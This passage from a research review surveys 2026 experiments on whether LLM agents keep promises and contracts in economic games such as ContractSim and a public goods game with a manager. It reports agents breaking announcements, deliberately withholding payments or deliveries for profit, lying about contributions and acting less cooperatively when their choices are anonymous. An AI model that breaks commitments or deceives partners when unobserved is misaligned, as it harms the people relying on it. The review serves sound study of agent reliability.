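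In Public Goods, Claude's agents came to cooperate more. With five players, the average payoff is 5 tokens plus half the average contribution. The average payoff for Claude's agents rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so their average contribution rose from zero to about 2.1 tokens. GPT-5.2's agents averaged 5.03 in the last round, so they were truthfully announcing that they would contribute almost nothing. Among the groups that became honest quickly, Claude's group in Public Goods is the clearest example of agents learning to promise tokens and then contribute them, though everyone in the game could see every breach.

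In the third pattern, the rate of broken announcements declined more gradually. In Weakest Link, it fell from 72% to 10% for Llama and from 57% to 11% for GPT-5.2. In the fishing game, it fell from 95% to 41% for Claude.

Broken announcements became more common only for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where they rose from 10% in the first round to between 31% and 38% from the fourth round on. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to rely on others to volunteer.

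In the same game, all the players can lose if each makes the same win-win departure and stays out. In the first round, Llama's agents broke 98% of their announcements and lost an average of $5, the worst possible result. Almost all of them had announced that they would volunteer, but nobody did in any of the 20 repetitions. Claude's groups also lost an average of $5 in the first round. Agents running on the same model may all see the same apparently harmless departure and make it at the same time.

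### A 98% break rate that hurt nobody

In the diner game, Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements and GPT-5.2 agents broke 97%. Llama agents still earned an average of $2.99 per round, almost as much as the $3 they would earn if everyone always ordered cheaply, while GPT-5.2 agents earned only $2.

GPT-5.2's agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while Llama's announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one almost every time. If one of Llama's agents had kept its word, it would have gained $3.80 and cost each of the others $1.20, so its departures were altruistic under the classification for the one-shot games. Llama 3.3 also ordered the cheap dish after every expensive announcement in those games. A poor record of keeping announcements can therefore reflect choices that benefit the other agents.

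Shi and colleagues don't explain why Llama announced the expensive dish. Its agents gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5, where 1 meant that the other agent "will definitely defect/lie", so they didn't seem to appreciate one another's generosity. But they were judging whether announcements were accurate, and the low ratings were fair by that standard.

Trust was almost as low among GPT-5.2's agents, at 1.17, so their continued promises to order cheaply probably misled nobody after the first few rounds. Guilt aversion would hardly discourage agents from breaking promises that nobody believes, because doing so disappoints nobody. A dislike of breaking their word would still discourage them, but there is no sign of such a dislike in these groups.

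### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also put one or two agents of one model in a group with agents of another. Llama lost the most in the diner game. When a single Llama agent announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned $0.82 a round on average, while the others earned $2.37. In a group with four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. Llama did worse when it announced last, earning $0.23 with GPT-5.2 and losing $0.10 with Claude.

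These averages show roughly who ordered what. If the four Claude agents always chose the expensive dish, Llama lost $1.80 whenever it ordered cheaply and gained $2 whenever it didn't. Llama's average of $0.02 and the Claude agents' average of $2.62 both imply that Llama ordered cheaply in about 52% of rounds. With GPT-5.2, the share was about 31%. In the conference abstract, Shi and colleagues mention payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points, which is the gap in any round where one agent orders cheaply and the other four don't.

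The paper attributes Llama's losses to Llama treating the others' announcements as commitments and adjusting its own choice to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. The figures only partly fit this explanation. Llama lost more to Claude, but when Llama announced first, Claude's deception rate was 14%, compared with 79% for GPT-5.2. Claude's agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish, and Llama still ordered the cheap one about half the time. Llama can lose money this way without being lied to, because an agent that tends to cooperate will lose to agents that never do.

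A lone agent from another model could do very well among four Llama agents. Claude earned $5.99 a round when it announced first, while the Llama agents earned $1.95. GPT-5.2 earned $6.31 when it announced last, close to the maximum of $6.80. But when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, Shi and colleagues report that Llama came out ahead by $2.85. They don't explain this result, which conflicts with their description of Llama as systematically exploited.

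Neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 gained much from the other in the diner game. Both ordered the expensive dish in almost every round and earned about $2. Shi and colleagues report that both announced the cheap dish in the first round but were truthfully announcing the expensive one by the fourth. This fits the results from groups in which four Claude agents played with one GPT-5.2 agent, which announced first. Over the ten rounds, the average deception rate in those groups was 10% for Claude and 21% for GPT-5.2. It fits less well with the results from groups in which GPT-5.2 was in the majority and the lone Claude agent announced first, where the rates were 44% for Claude and 66% for GPT-5.2.

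One agent can earn more than another without exploiting it. The largest gap in payoffs appeared in the El Farol Bar game, where a lone Claude agent averaged $8.55 a round and the four Llama agents averaged $0.04. The Llama agents almost always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home. Claude usually went and found the bar nearly empty, and its going did not reduce the Llama agents' payoffs.

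## Simulated contracts that AI agents negotiate and then perform

In the announcement games, each promise covered a single choice. Sajja and colleagues tested something closer to a real deal in ContractSim, a simulation where each side has to keep a written contract for eleven weeks while prices change and food spoils. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the main setting, a customer with $200 buys pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer that starts with $20 or $40. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer delivers in the five even-numbered ones. In each delivery week, some of the caterer's stored ingredients spoil, and the caterer then sees the current prices, places an order and cooks with whatever arrives. In the most uncertain versions of the game, a caterer that pays for six units of mozzarella receives between three and six. The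 customer cannot get a refund, and neither side can send a message after signing.

The contracts in ContractSim are written in ordinary English, and it is up to the agents to carry them out. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* also covers agreements written as code, which a computer can evaluate by running them.

The agents reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, though many were poor. Sajja and colleagues calculated the probability that a careful caterer would satisfy each contract. It averaged 90%, but was below the required 95% for 23% of the contracts. No contract included a clause on what should happen if the caterer failed to satisfy it, unless the researchers had prompted the agents to consider such clauses. In about 15% of the deals, at least one side could expect to end up worse off than with no contract.

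A caterer that signs a contract it can barely satisfy may break it unintentionally. Sajja and colleagues therefore tested performance on 180 synthetic contracts instead of the deals the agents had struck. A computer search set the prices, quantities and payments. Each model performed all 180 contracts in both roles against three programmed opponents, for 3,240 games in total. Every contract allowed either side to stop performing permanently once the other had violated it.

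### What each side can see

Because only the caterer sees its stock, costs and losses, the visibility of a breach depends on who commits it and when.

| Breach | What the other side knows | What the other side can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caterer delivers too little in weeks 2 to 8 | The shortfall, but not its cause | Withhold the remaining payments |
| Caterer delivers too little in week 10 | The shortfall, but not its cause | Withhold the last payment |
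| Customer underpays in weeks 1 to 9 | Exactly what happened | Stop delivering |
| Customer underpays in week 11 | Exactly what happened | Nothing |

A short delivery is therefore an ambiguous breach, and a missing last payment is noticed too late. Every breach in ContractSim is visible, because the customer can count the dishes and their quality doesn't vary.

### Three reference players

Sajja and colleagues programmed three players to serve as both opponents and baselines. Let U(π, σ) be an agent's expected payoff from following plan π when the other side follows plan σ. As before, *C* denotes the contract's terms.

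- The *complier* maximises U(π, σ) among the plans for which P(*C* is satisfied) ≥ 0.95, on the assumption that the other side complies too. If no plan reaches 95%, a complying caterer chooses the most reliable one. It goes on complying even if the other side cheats.
- The *exploiter* maximises U(π, π_c), where π_c is the complier's plan. It ignores the contract.
- The *conditional complier* follows π_c while *D* = 0 and switches to the best response to an exploiter once *D* = 1. *D* starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when the player observes the other side violating the contract.

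In the simulation, the exploiter does nothing. As a caterer, it never buys ingredients, which is the most profitable plan against a customer that pays regardless. As a customer, it never pays, which is only roughly its best plan because a caterer with little money needs the early payments to buy food. The conditional complier also does nothing once *D* is 1.

*D* depends on what the player observes, so a hidden breach would leave it at 0. If a caterer secretly replaced organic vegetables with ordinary ones, a conditional complier would keep paying for organic food until the contract ended.

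The conditional complier also ignores the cause of a shortfall. Some of the contracts let the caterer make up a missed delivery the following week, substitute other dishes or accept a smaller payment. If no clause covers the shortfall, the customer stops paying, whether the caterer cheated or was unlucky. A dishonest caterer therefore benefits less from ambiguity about the cause than it would with a customer that considered excuses.

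### When stopping is a weak threat

The customer pays before it receives anything, so the threat to stop protects the caterer much better than it protects the customer. An exploiting customer that faces a conditional complier gets no food and gains nothing from the deal, while an honest customer gains about $144 on average. An exploiting caterer keeps the first payment, delivers nothing and earns about $56, compared with $49 for an honest one. That difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that honest caterers earned more.

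A contract that Sajja and colleagues print in full shows how the payment schedule creates the temptation to breach. In each delivery week, the caterer owes two pizzas, two pastas and two soups, which together cost $36 at the agreed prices. The customer owes $62 in week 1, $68 in week 3, and then $12, $31, $1 and $6. By week 3, the customer has paid $130 of the $180 total and received one of the five deliveries.

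The caterer now has $50 left to collect and four deliveries to make. A pizza takes one unit each of mozzarella, basil and tomato, a pasta takes mozzarella and basil, and a soup takes tomato, so every delivery uses four units of each ingredient. Each delivery's ingredients cost $24 at average prices and $16 at the lowest possible ones. Unless the caterer has stock left over, the remaining deliveries will cost at least $64 and probably about $96. A caterer that cared only about profit would breach, even though the customer would see the breach and could stop all payments in response.

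The same contract gives the customer a much smaller temptation. The customer can keep the last $6 after the final delivery, and the caterer can do nothing about it.

### How often the models broke their contracts

The table covers games against the conditional complier. It counts only unilateral defection, so it excludes agents that stopped performing after their opponent's breach. The last column compares the model's average payoff with what a conditional complier earned in its place.

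| Agent | Games with unilateral defection | Defections judged deliberate | Effect on own payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 27.2% | 89.6% | +$3.30 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 44.4% | 96.3% | +$12.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 90.0% | 94.9% | +$22.30 |
| Conditional complier, customer | 0.0% | | |
| Claude Opus 5, caterer | 41.7% | 89.3% | +$5.00 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, caterer | 16.1% | 27.6% | −$8.30 |
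| GPT-5.6 Sol, caterer | 28.9% | 50.0% | +$5.70 |
| Conditional complier, caterer | 2.8% | | |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in nine games out of ten, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the food. It still made about 83% of the payments it owed before any breach by the caterer, so it looks fairly reliable if judged by individual payments rather than whole contracts.

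Sajja and colleagues don't report what these breaches cost the caterer, but when the last payment is withheld, the caterer loses as much as the other side gains. If all of GPT-5.6 Sol's extra $22.30 came from withholding such payments, it took close to half of the $49 that an honest caterer would otherwise have earned.

Claude broke the fewest contracts as a customer but the most as a caterer. Gemini was the most reliable caterer but broke 44% of its contracts as a customer.

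The programmed caterer failed in only 5 of 180 games (2.8%), fewer than one would expect. Before adding clauses to excuse shortfalls, Sajja and colleagues designed the contracts for the uncertain versions of the game so that a careful caterer would have about a 50% to 90% chance of satisfying them. The excusing clauses account for some of the difference. The main experiment also used a single random seed, the number from which the program generates its prices and losses, so the caterers may have been unusually lucky. The models faced similar conditions, so comparing them with the programmed caterer is still informative, but 2.8% is a poor guide to how often honest caterers fall short in general.

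All three models were better at responding to cheating than at refraining from it. When the exploiter cheated first, the models stopped performing at some point in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. Claude was the slowest to react. As a caterer, it lost an average of $19.60 feeding a customer that never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent nothing.

### Deliberate breaches and honest mistakes

To find out why agents breached, Sajja and colleagues gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, each agent's reasoning from the week of its first unilateral defection and its record of orders, deliveries and payments. The judge sorted these breaches into three kinds. In a *deliberate* breach, the agent knowingly did less than it owed in order to profit. In a *planning failure*, it meant to comply but ran out of ingredients or money, or did not follow its plan. In the third kind, it misread the contract and believed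 its action was allowed.

The judge found no planning failures among customers, which makes sense because paying a bill requires no planning beyond keeping enough money. Among caterers, planning failures made up 9% of Claude's breaches, 32% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 66% of Gemini's.

Claude's caterers breached deliberately in 67 of their 180 games (37%). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge found 22 deliberate breaches (12%), but another 8 breaches had no usable reasoning. Gemini's caterers broke about one contract in six, but did so deliberately in only 8 games (4%).

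Sajja and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. The judge made a single pass, and it comes from the same company as one of the models it judged. The judge also had no usable reasoning for 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer. Those breaches are probably deliberate too, since the model usually withheld the last payment, which is hard to do by accident.

Sajja and colleagues print the reasoning of a Claude agent playing a caterer. The agent delivered everything it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It then compared the payment it would forfeit with the cost of performing and chose to breach. Under the printed contract, a purely self-interested agent would make the same calculation after week 3.

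### Easier contracts did not help

Sajja and colleagues found that unilateral defection barely changed as the odds of satisfying the contract rose in the four versions of the game that involve chance. It also didn't fall when they added clauses that let the caterer substitute dishes, make up a shortfall later or accept a smaller payment. If breaches mostly came from difficulty, agents should have broken fewer contracts when the contracts were easier to satisfy.

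This fits the finding that most breaches were deliberate, since a clause that excuses accidents doesn't help an agent that has decided to stop performing. But the result is an average over all three models, so it might hide an improvement among Gemini's caterers, whose breaches were mostly planning failures.

### A contract the agent never made

Sajja and colleagues started a new agent for each game and falsely told it that it had negotiated the contract. The agent saw no record of any negotiation and had to keep terms that it had neither proposed nor accepted.

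The assigned announcements in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* have the same weakness, and Vanberg's results suggest that this would matter a great deal for people. An LLM agent may not distinguish its own promises from assigned ones, since in both cases it has only text about what it agreed to. But an agent that has argued for its terms over many rounds can also read its own words, including any assurances it gave, which might make it more or less reliable. ContractSim can't settle this, because Sajja and colleagues never had agents perform contracts the agents themselves had negotiated.

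None of these breaches would count as abandoning an agreement under the definition in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between AI agents. The agent itself must have publicly made a commitment specific enough for its partner to rely on, then acted against it without first retracting or renegotiating it. In ContractSim, the performing agent made no such commitment itself and had no way to renegotiate. For example, a caterer that foresaw a bad week couldn't warn its customer or ask to be released from part of the order.

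### Forbidding breach, or mentioning future deals

The instructions for the main experiment gave agents a reason to cheat. Sajja and colleagues told customers to perform the contract in a way that maximised their private utility, defined as the money left over plus the value of the food. They told caterers to maximise profit. They did not tell either side whether breaking the contract was acceptable.

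They then repeated the experiment with one extra instruction at a time:

- *Prohibition* told the agent to avoid "unilaterally violating the contract" and to plan ahead so that it would never have to.
- *Repetition* told it that it was in a repeated game, and that a violation might cost it future contracts with the same partner.
- *Planning* told it to plan ahead under uncertainty and consider several possible outcomes.

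Prohibition and repetition both reduced defection rates, from between 16% and 90% to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Planning had no significant effect, which suggests that the agents weren't simply responding to a longer prompt or a reminder to think ahead.

The agents earned less when they were honest. When customers received both the prohibition and the warning about future contracts, their payoffs fell towards those of the conditional complier, so most of their earlier advantage had come from breaking contracts. Gemini's customers still earned more than the conditional complier, but only because they kept breaking contracts. Caterers ended up earning much less than the conditional complier. An honest caterer has to decide how much extra to order in case some of it goes missing, and the models are probably worse at this than a program that calculates the best order. Even without the extra instructions,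 Gemini's caterers broke the fewest contracts and earned $8.30 less than the program.

### Motive, obedience or expected punishment?

Obedience best explains the prohibition's effect, because the prohibition changed what the agent's principal had asked for without adding any penalty. A firm that wants an honest agent can apparently get one most of the time by asking. This is less reassuring for the firm's customers, who can't see the instructions and know that honesty reduces the firm's profit. Sajja and colleagues raise this concern, warning that without real institutional incentives both principals and agents may favour defection.

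The repetition instruction worked by making the agent expect enforcement. There were no future contracts, but the agent had been told there might be, so it had something to lose by cheating. The instruction matters most for the last payment, because a caterer that expects to deal with the customer again can punish a missing payment by refusing the next contract. A purely self-interested agent could respond to the instruction in the same way, but it would go back to cheating if the caterer could never discover the breach. ContractSim doesn't test undetectable breaches.

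Results under the original instructions are better evidence of an internal motive than results under either addition, because some agents kept their contracts without being told to and with nothing to gain. All three models performed the same 180 contracts as customers. GPT-5.6 Sol broke 90% of them and Claude broke 27%, so in at least 63% of the contracts, Claude paid in full and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. In most of these cases, Claude could presumably have withheld the last payment without risk, and its instructions gave it a reason to.

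A dislike of breaking contracts would explain this, but there are other possible explanations. Claude may have read the instruction to "perform the contract" as an order to pay what it owed. It may have suspected that a breach would have consequences outside the game. Or it may have paid each scheduled amount without considering an alternative. Sajja and colleagues could have checked the last possibility by having the judge read the reasoning from games in which the customer paid in full, but they classified only breaches.

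As a caterer, Claude deliberately broke 37% of its contracts, which also counts against a general motive to honour them. It might have a weaker motive that is enough to stop it from taking a little extra at the end of a deal but not enough to make it perform a contract at a loss. The printed example fits this explanation, but one example can't establish it.

Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol also defected more often when the contract involved a different business and larger sums. Sajja and colleagues retold one version of the catering game as a contract for hotel cleaning, with all sums multiplied by 100, and as a contract for AI computing services, with all sums multiplied by 1,000. They changed nothing else. Across both roles and all three opponents, Claude's rate of unilateral defection was 32% in catering, 44% in hotel cleaning and 57% in AI services. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 58% to 63% and then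 70%, while Gemini's stayed between 23% and 27%. Because the business and the sums changed together, either could have caused the increases.

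## Experiments that change what others can see or punish

Several studies from 2026 change what others see or how they can respond, unlike ContractSim, where every breach was visible. But none of these studies completely hides a broken promise from the agent that relied on it.

### Telling an agent that its choice is anonymous

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In the main trials, the model also saw its opponent's recent choices and a public score from −5 to +5 that summed them up.

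In half of these 1,000 trials, the researchers told the model that its choice would go on a public record for future opponents to see. Cooperating would raise its score by 1 and defecting would lower it by 1. In the other half, they told the model that its choice was anonymous and would not be recorded.

The five models were small, and anyone can download them. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. As a group, they cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when the choice was public. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which are ordinary instruction-following models, the difference was only 3.9 points, and at some opponent scores they cooperated more when the choice was anonymous. Jung and colleagues report these differences only for each group, so a single model could account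 for much of the 11.6 points.

The opponent's record affected the models' cooperation much more than the prospect of having a record themselves. Reasoning models cooperated 53.2 percentage points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, and the other two models 37.2 points more often. When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected slightly more against opponents with a perfect score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues suggest that these models may exploit very trustworthy partners when it can't hurt their reputation.

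The players made no promises in this game, so defecting broke no commitment. Defection most resembled a breach detected too late, because a player who cooperated and got nothing could tell that the other had defected.

The public record may not have been much of a threat either. The researchers told each model that it was playing a single round, so a model that took this literally had no reason to expect future opponents. The models may have cooperated more because they assumed there would be later games, or because they behave better when they expect others to see their choice.

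### Promises to a group with a manager

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied agents that make promises and may face punishment for breaking them. In each round of their Hierarchical Game, five agents receive 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a pool, which grows by 60% and is then shared equally. For each token it contributes, an agent loses 0.68 tokens overall and each of the others gains 0.32. In most of the experiments, agents could also send messages, including public statements of how much they would contribute.

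In some versions, one agent is the manager and sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. If a worker promises 15 tokens and gives none, the manager can see and punish the breach, but the other workers may know only that somebody gave less than promised.

The manager can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, and each token spent takes 3 from the target. A worker gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20 of its own, and the manager can cancel this gain by spending 5. If the punishment works, the manager gets back 6.4 tokens in every later round in which that worker contributes everything, so even a selfish manager may have a reason to punish.

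Across all experiments, Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its promises and Grok 3 broke 0.9%. Seyedin and colleagues describe Qwen's rate as about ten times that of any other model. They counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or by more than 25%. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn vague statements into numbers, so a message that merely sounded generous could count as a promise of about 17.5 tokens.

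The printed prompt requires the public message and the contribution in a single response. If the agents always answered this way, they could not read the others' messages or change their minds between promising and acting, so a broken promise would have been insincere from the start.

### Did the manager make the difference?

Seyedin and colleagues report that the threat of punishment by a manager raised Grok's cooperation from 16% to 100%. Qwen's cooperation rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group got its manager, but Qwen still broke 13% to 33% of its promises. They conclude that governance can change what agents do but not whether they lie about it.

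However, the groups with a manager could also send messages, while the comparison groups could not. Seyedin and colleagues tested messages without a manager in a separate experiment. The table shows how often agents cooperated in groups without a manager, including two separate runs without messages.

| Model | No messages, first run | No messages, second run | Public and private messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
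| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 55.5% | 93% |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 4.5% | 95% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0% | 62% |

Messages alone brought Grok to 95%, so the manager can account for only about 5 of the 84 points. Without a manager, Qwen reached 62% and broke 20.3% of its promises, a breach rate within the range for groups that had a manager. The manager may have had little effect on either model.

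These rates also don't measure how much agents gave, because Seyedin and colleagues counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. In silent groups, Claude cooperated 100% of the time but gave only half of its tokens. An agent that promised 15 tokens and gave 1 would count as both cooperating and lying.

A better test of the manager comes from groups that mixed five of the six models and could always send messages. With an elected manager, cooperation was 99% to 100% in every mix. Without one, it was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five mixes that included Qwen, but half a point lower in the mix that left Qwen out. In mixes with both Qwen and Grok, the two models' contributions fell towards zero by the last of the 20 rounds. Enforcement therefore seems to matter when a group contains agents that would otherwise stop contributing, though Seyedin and colleagues ran each mix without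 a manager only twice.

The threat of punishment may be enough to sustain cooperation, even if no one is punished. In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues put a permanent manager running on one model in charge of four workers running on another. Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managers, and the results list no punishments or rewards by these managers.

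Agents also made private deals in which one offered a reward for another's vote in the election for manager. These deals are closer to bargaining than a promise to the whole group is. Agents carried out only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from beginning to end. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. Nothing in the game enforced such deals, although an agent could remember who had broken one with it.

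### Hiding the punishment but not the breach

Seyedin and colleagues also changed who could see the manager's punishments. In the transparent version, every agent saw who had been punished, by how much and why. In the hidden version, only the target learned about the punishment. In the anonymous version, the target saw that it had lost tokens but not who had taken them or why. The table shows the share of promises that agents broke in the transparent and anonymous versions.

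| Model | Transparent punishment | Anonymous punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

In all three versions, the manager saw every contribution and could impose the same penalties, so breaches were equally visible and punishable. The versions differed in how much agents could learn from a punishment. An agent that loses tokens without explanation may not connect the loss with its broken promise, and the others can't learn from its example. Seyedin and colleagues describe the behavior as cheating when no one is watching, but if agents broke more promises, it may be because they understood the threat less well.

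The increases are also too small to be reliable. Each version had at most five groups of five agents playing 20 rounds, or 500 turns per model, so GPT-4o's 2.4% represents at most 12 messages. The transparent figures come from an earlier set of games, and separate runs of the same condition can differ widely: without messages or a manager, DeepSeek's cooperation rate was 64% in one run and 97% in another. Gemini broke more promises when punishment was hidden (11.3%) than when it was anonymous, which doesn't fit the idea that honesty falls steadily as punishment becomes harder to see. The source of the Gemini and DeepSeek figures is also unclear, because the paper's description of this experiment lists only the other four models.

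Seyedin and colleagues ran these games in June 2026 and describe each of the six models as its company's strongest generally available one. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models by then, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

### Comparing different kinds of enforcement

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of making cooperation pay. They used four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and told every agent to maximise its own points. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each game had a plain version and five others:

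- *Repetition*: the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. They can see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- *Simple reputation*: players get new partners each round and see each partner's recent actions.
- *Detailed reputation*: players also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on further back.
- *Mediation*: players can let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone knows in advance.
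- *Contracts*: players can agree to pay one another depending on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the group voted on which to use. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 2 points each, a mediator could be set to cooperate for both players if both delegated to it and to defect otherwise. A contract could require anyone who defected against a cooperator to pay the victim 2 points. This would reduce the defector's payoff from 3 points to 1 and raise the victim's from 0 to 2. A selfish player would then cooperate whatever the other player did.

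Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, detailed reputation, mediation and contracts can each support full cooperation among selfish players. In games with several rounds, this requires a high enough chance that play continues. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects while the other cooperates earns 3 points, and each player earns 2 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect. By the formula from Sajja and colleagues, the chance of another round must therefore be at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 50%. The experiment used 80%.

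The table shows average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results for a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Arrangement | All six agents equally common | After better earners spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
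| Simple reputation | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Detailed reputation | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any of these arrangements, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. They had been told to maximise their points, and under that instruction they showed little inclination to cooperate for its own sake. When they did cooperate, they most often explained it as a way to earn more. They had made no promises, so this isn't evidence that they would break one.

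Reputation worked much less well than repetition, even though both give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. An agent that cheats a partner it will meet again can expect that partner to respond, whereas reputation depends on strangers reading the agent's record and acting on it. The models punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they did not reliably reward good ones. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

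Reputation was less effective in the detailed version than in the simple one, and in the prisoner's dilemma, showing more past rounds was associated with less cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly. A customer's agent might have the same trouble using a caterer's full delivery history, even if every entry were accurate.

These experiments never made a breach hard to detect. Players saw accurate records of past actions, and the simulation automatically made every payment a contract required, so no agent could sign a contract and then refuse to pay. The high score for contracts therefore shows that agents can negotiate useful rules and respond to them when enforcement is certain, but not that they would keep the same agreement if payment were left to them, as it was in ContractSim.

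### Recognising a bad partner

Reputation is harder to rely on when a bad partner tries to hide. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate a series of 20 projects. Each deal covered five issues with four options each and needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but had to give public reasons that suited the organisation it claimed to represent. The other four could always have reached a deal acceptable to all of them without this agent's vote.

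After each negotiation, the agents rated how much they trusted one another, and they carried only these ratings into the next negotiation. Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of producing the ratings. In the first, the agent counted instances of good and bad conduct, such as a compromise or an unexplained reversal of an earlier endorsement, and a formula turned the counts into a score. In the second, the agent followed a fixed list of criteria, and in the third, it chose its own.

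The main results cover Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth negotiation, in groups with two hard bargainers, agents ranked the saboteur least trustworthy in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments. But having the ratings did not significantly increase the number of deals. Agents reached more deals only when the researchers also advised them on how to use the ratings in their proposals and votes, and even then the benefit depended on the model.

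The effect was clearest for Grok in groups with one hard bargainer and three more flexible agents. Without ratings, these groups reached a deal in 45.5% of negotiations.

| How agents rated one another | Ratings only | The same ratings, with advice | Advice from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts of good and bad conduct | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Fixed criteria | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
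| Agent's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

In the middle column, agents received the ratings that others had formed without advice, so better ratings can't explain the increase. The agents had the information they needed but used it badly. Advice alone wasn't enough, because agents reached fewer deals when the researchers gave Grok the same advice but replaced its ratings with random ones. With two hard bargainers in the group, Grok gained only 3.5 to 8 points in the same comparison, which could be due to chance.

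Many negotiations failed because a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected an acceptable deal. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of the failed negotiations between Gemini agents that had ratings. These agents usually knew who the saboteur was but hardly ever noticed that their own vote was decisive because the saboteur was certain to vote no.

Even when an offer was good enough for them, the agents accepted it 46% to 58% of the time from someone they trusted and only 19% to 42% of the time from someone they distrusted. An agent with a bad reputation could therefore expect worse treatment, which matters for deterrence. But the agents sometimes distrusted the wrong agent. When Gemini used the fixed criteria and voted on proposals from agents it distrusted, most of those votes were on proposals from honest hard bargainers, not the saboteur.

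For the caterer, these results suggest that detection alone isn't enough. Suppose a customer that detects a breach stops buying only with probability *u*. The caterer then stays honest if

puδv/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

If future trade is worth 90 to the caterer and cheating gains it 20, deterrence requires *p* × *u*, the chance that the customer detects a breach and acts on it, to be at least 0.22. A customer that detects 40% of breaches would deter the caterer if it always acted on them, but not if it acted on only half, because 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.2.

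In Sarker and colleagues' experiment, the saboteur's aim was secret but all its votes and arguments were public, so the other negotiators had up to 15 rounds of evidence from every negotiation. The experiment therefore did not test hidden breaches of agreements, which would leave no such evidence.

### When the record blames the wrong agent

A record can also make an agent look bad for something it did not choose to do. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a stag hunt, a game in which players gain most by cooperating, but only if enough others do too. In the main example, five agents take turns choosing stag or hare, and each can see the earlier choices. An agent that chooses stag earns 4 points if at least three agents choose it and nothing otherwise, while an agent that chooses hare always earns 2.

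The simulation secretly reversed every choice made by one to four agents. If an affected agent chose stag, the simulation played hare for it, recorded hare, and had the same model write a plausible reason for choosing hare. The record was therefore accurate about the move played but misleading about the agent's choice.

Groups succeeded 97% of the time when the simulation reversed one agent's choices, and 12% of the time when it reversed four agents' choices. The reversals themselves caused most of this drop. If all five agents choose stag and the simulation reverses three of them, only two stag choices remain, one fewer than the group needs. With four agents affected, 78% of groups would have succeeded if the agents' original choices had counted.

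Agents did respond to what they saw, choosing stag less often as reversals became more common. Liu and colleagues compared their choices with a simple rule. Let *q* be the chance that each of the other four agents is recorded as choosing stag, and suppose their choices are independent. A player who chooses stag then needs at least two of the four to do the same, so its expected payoff is

4 × [1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³].

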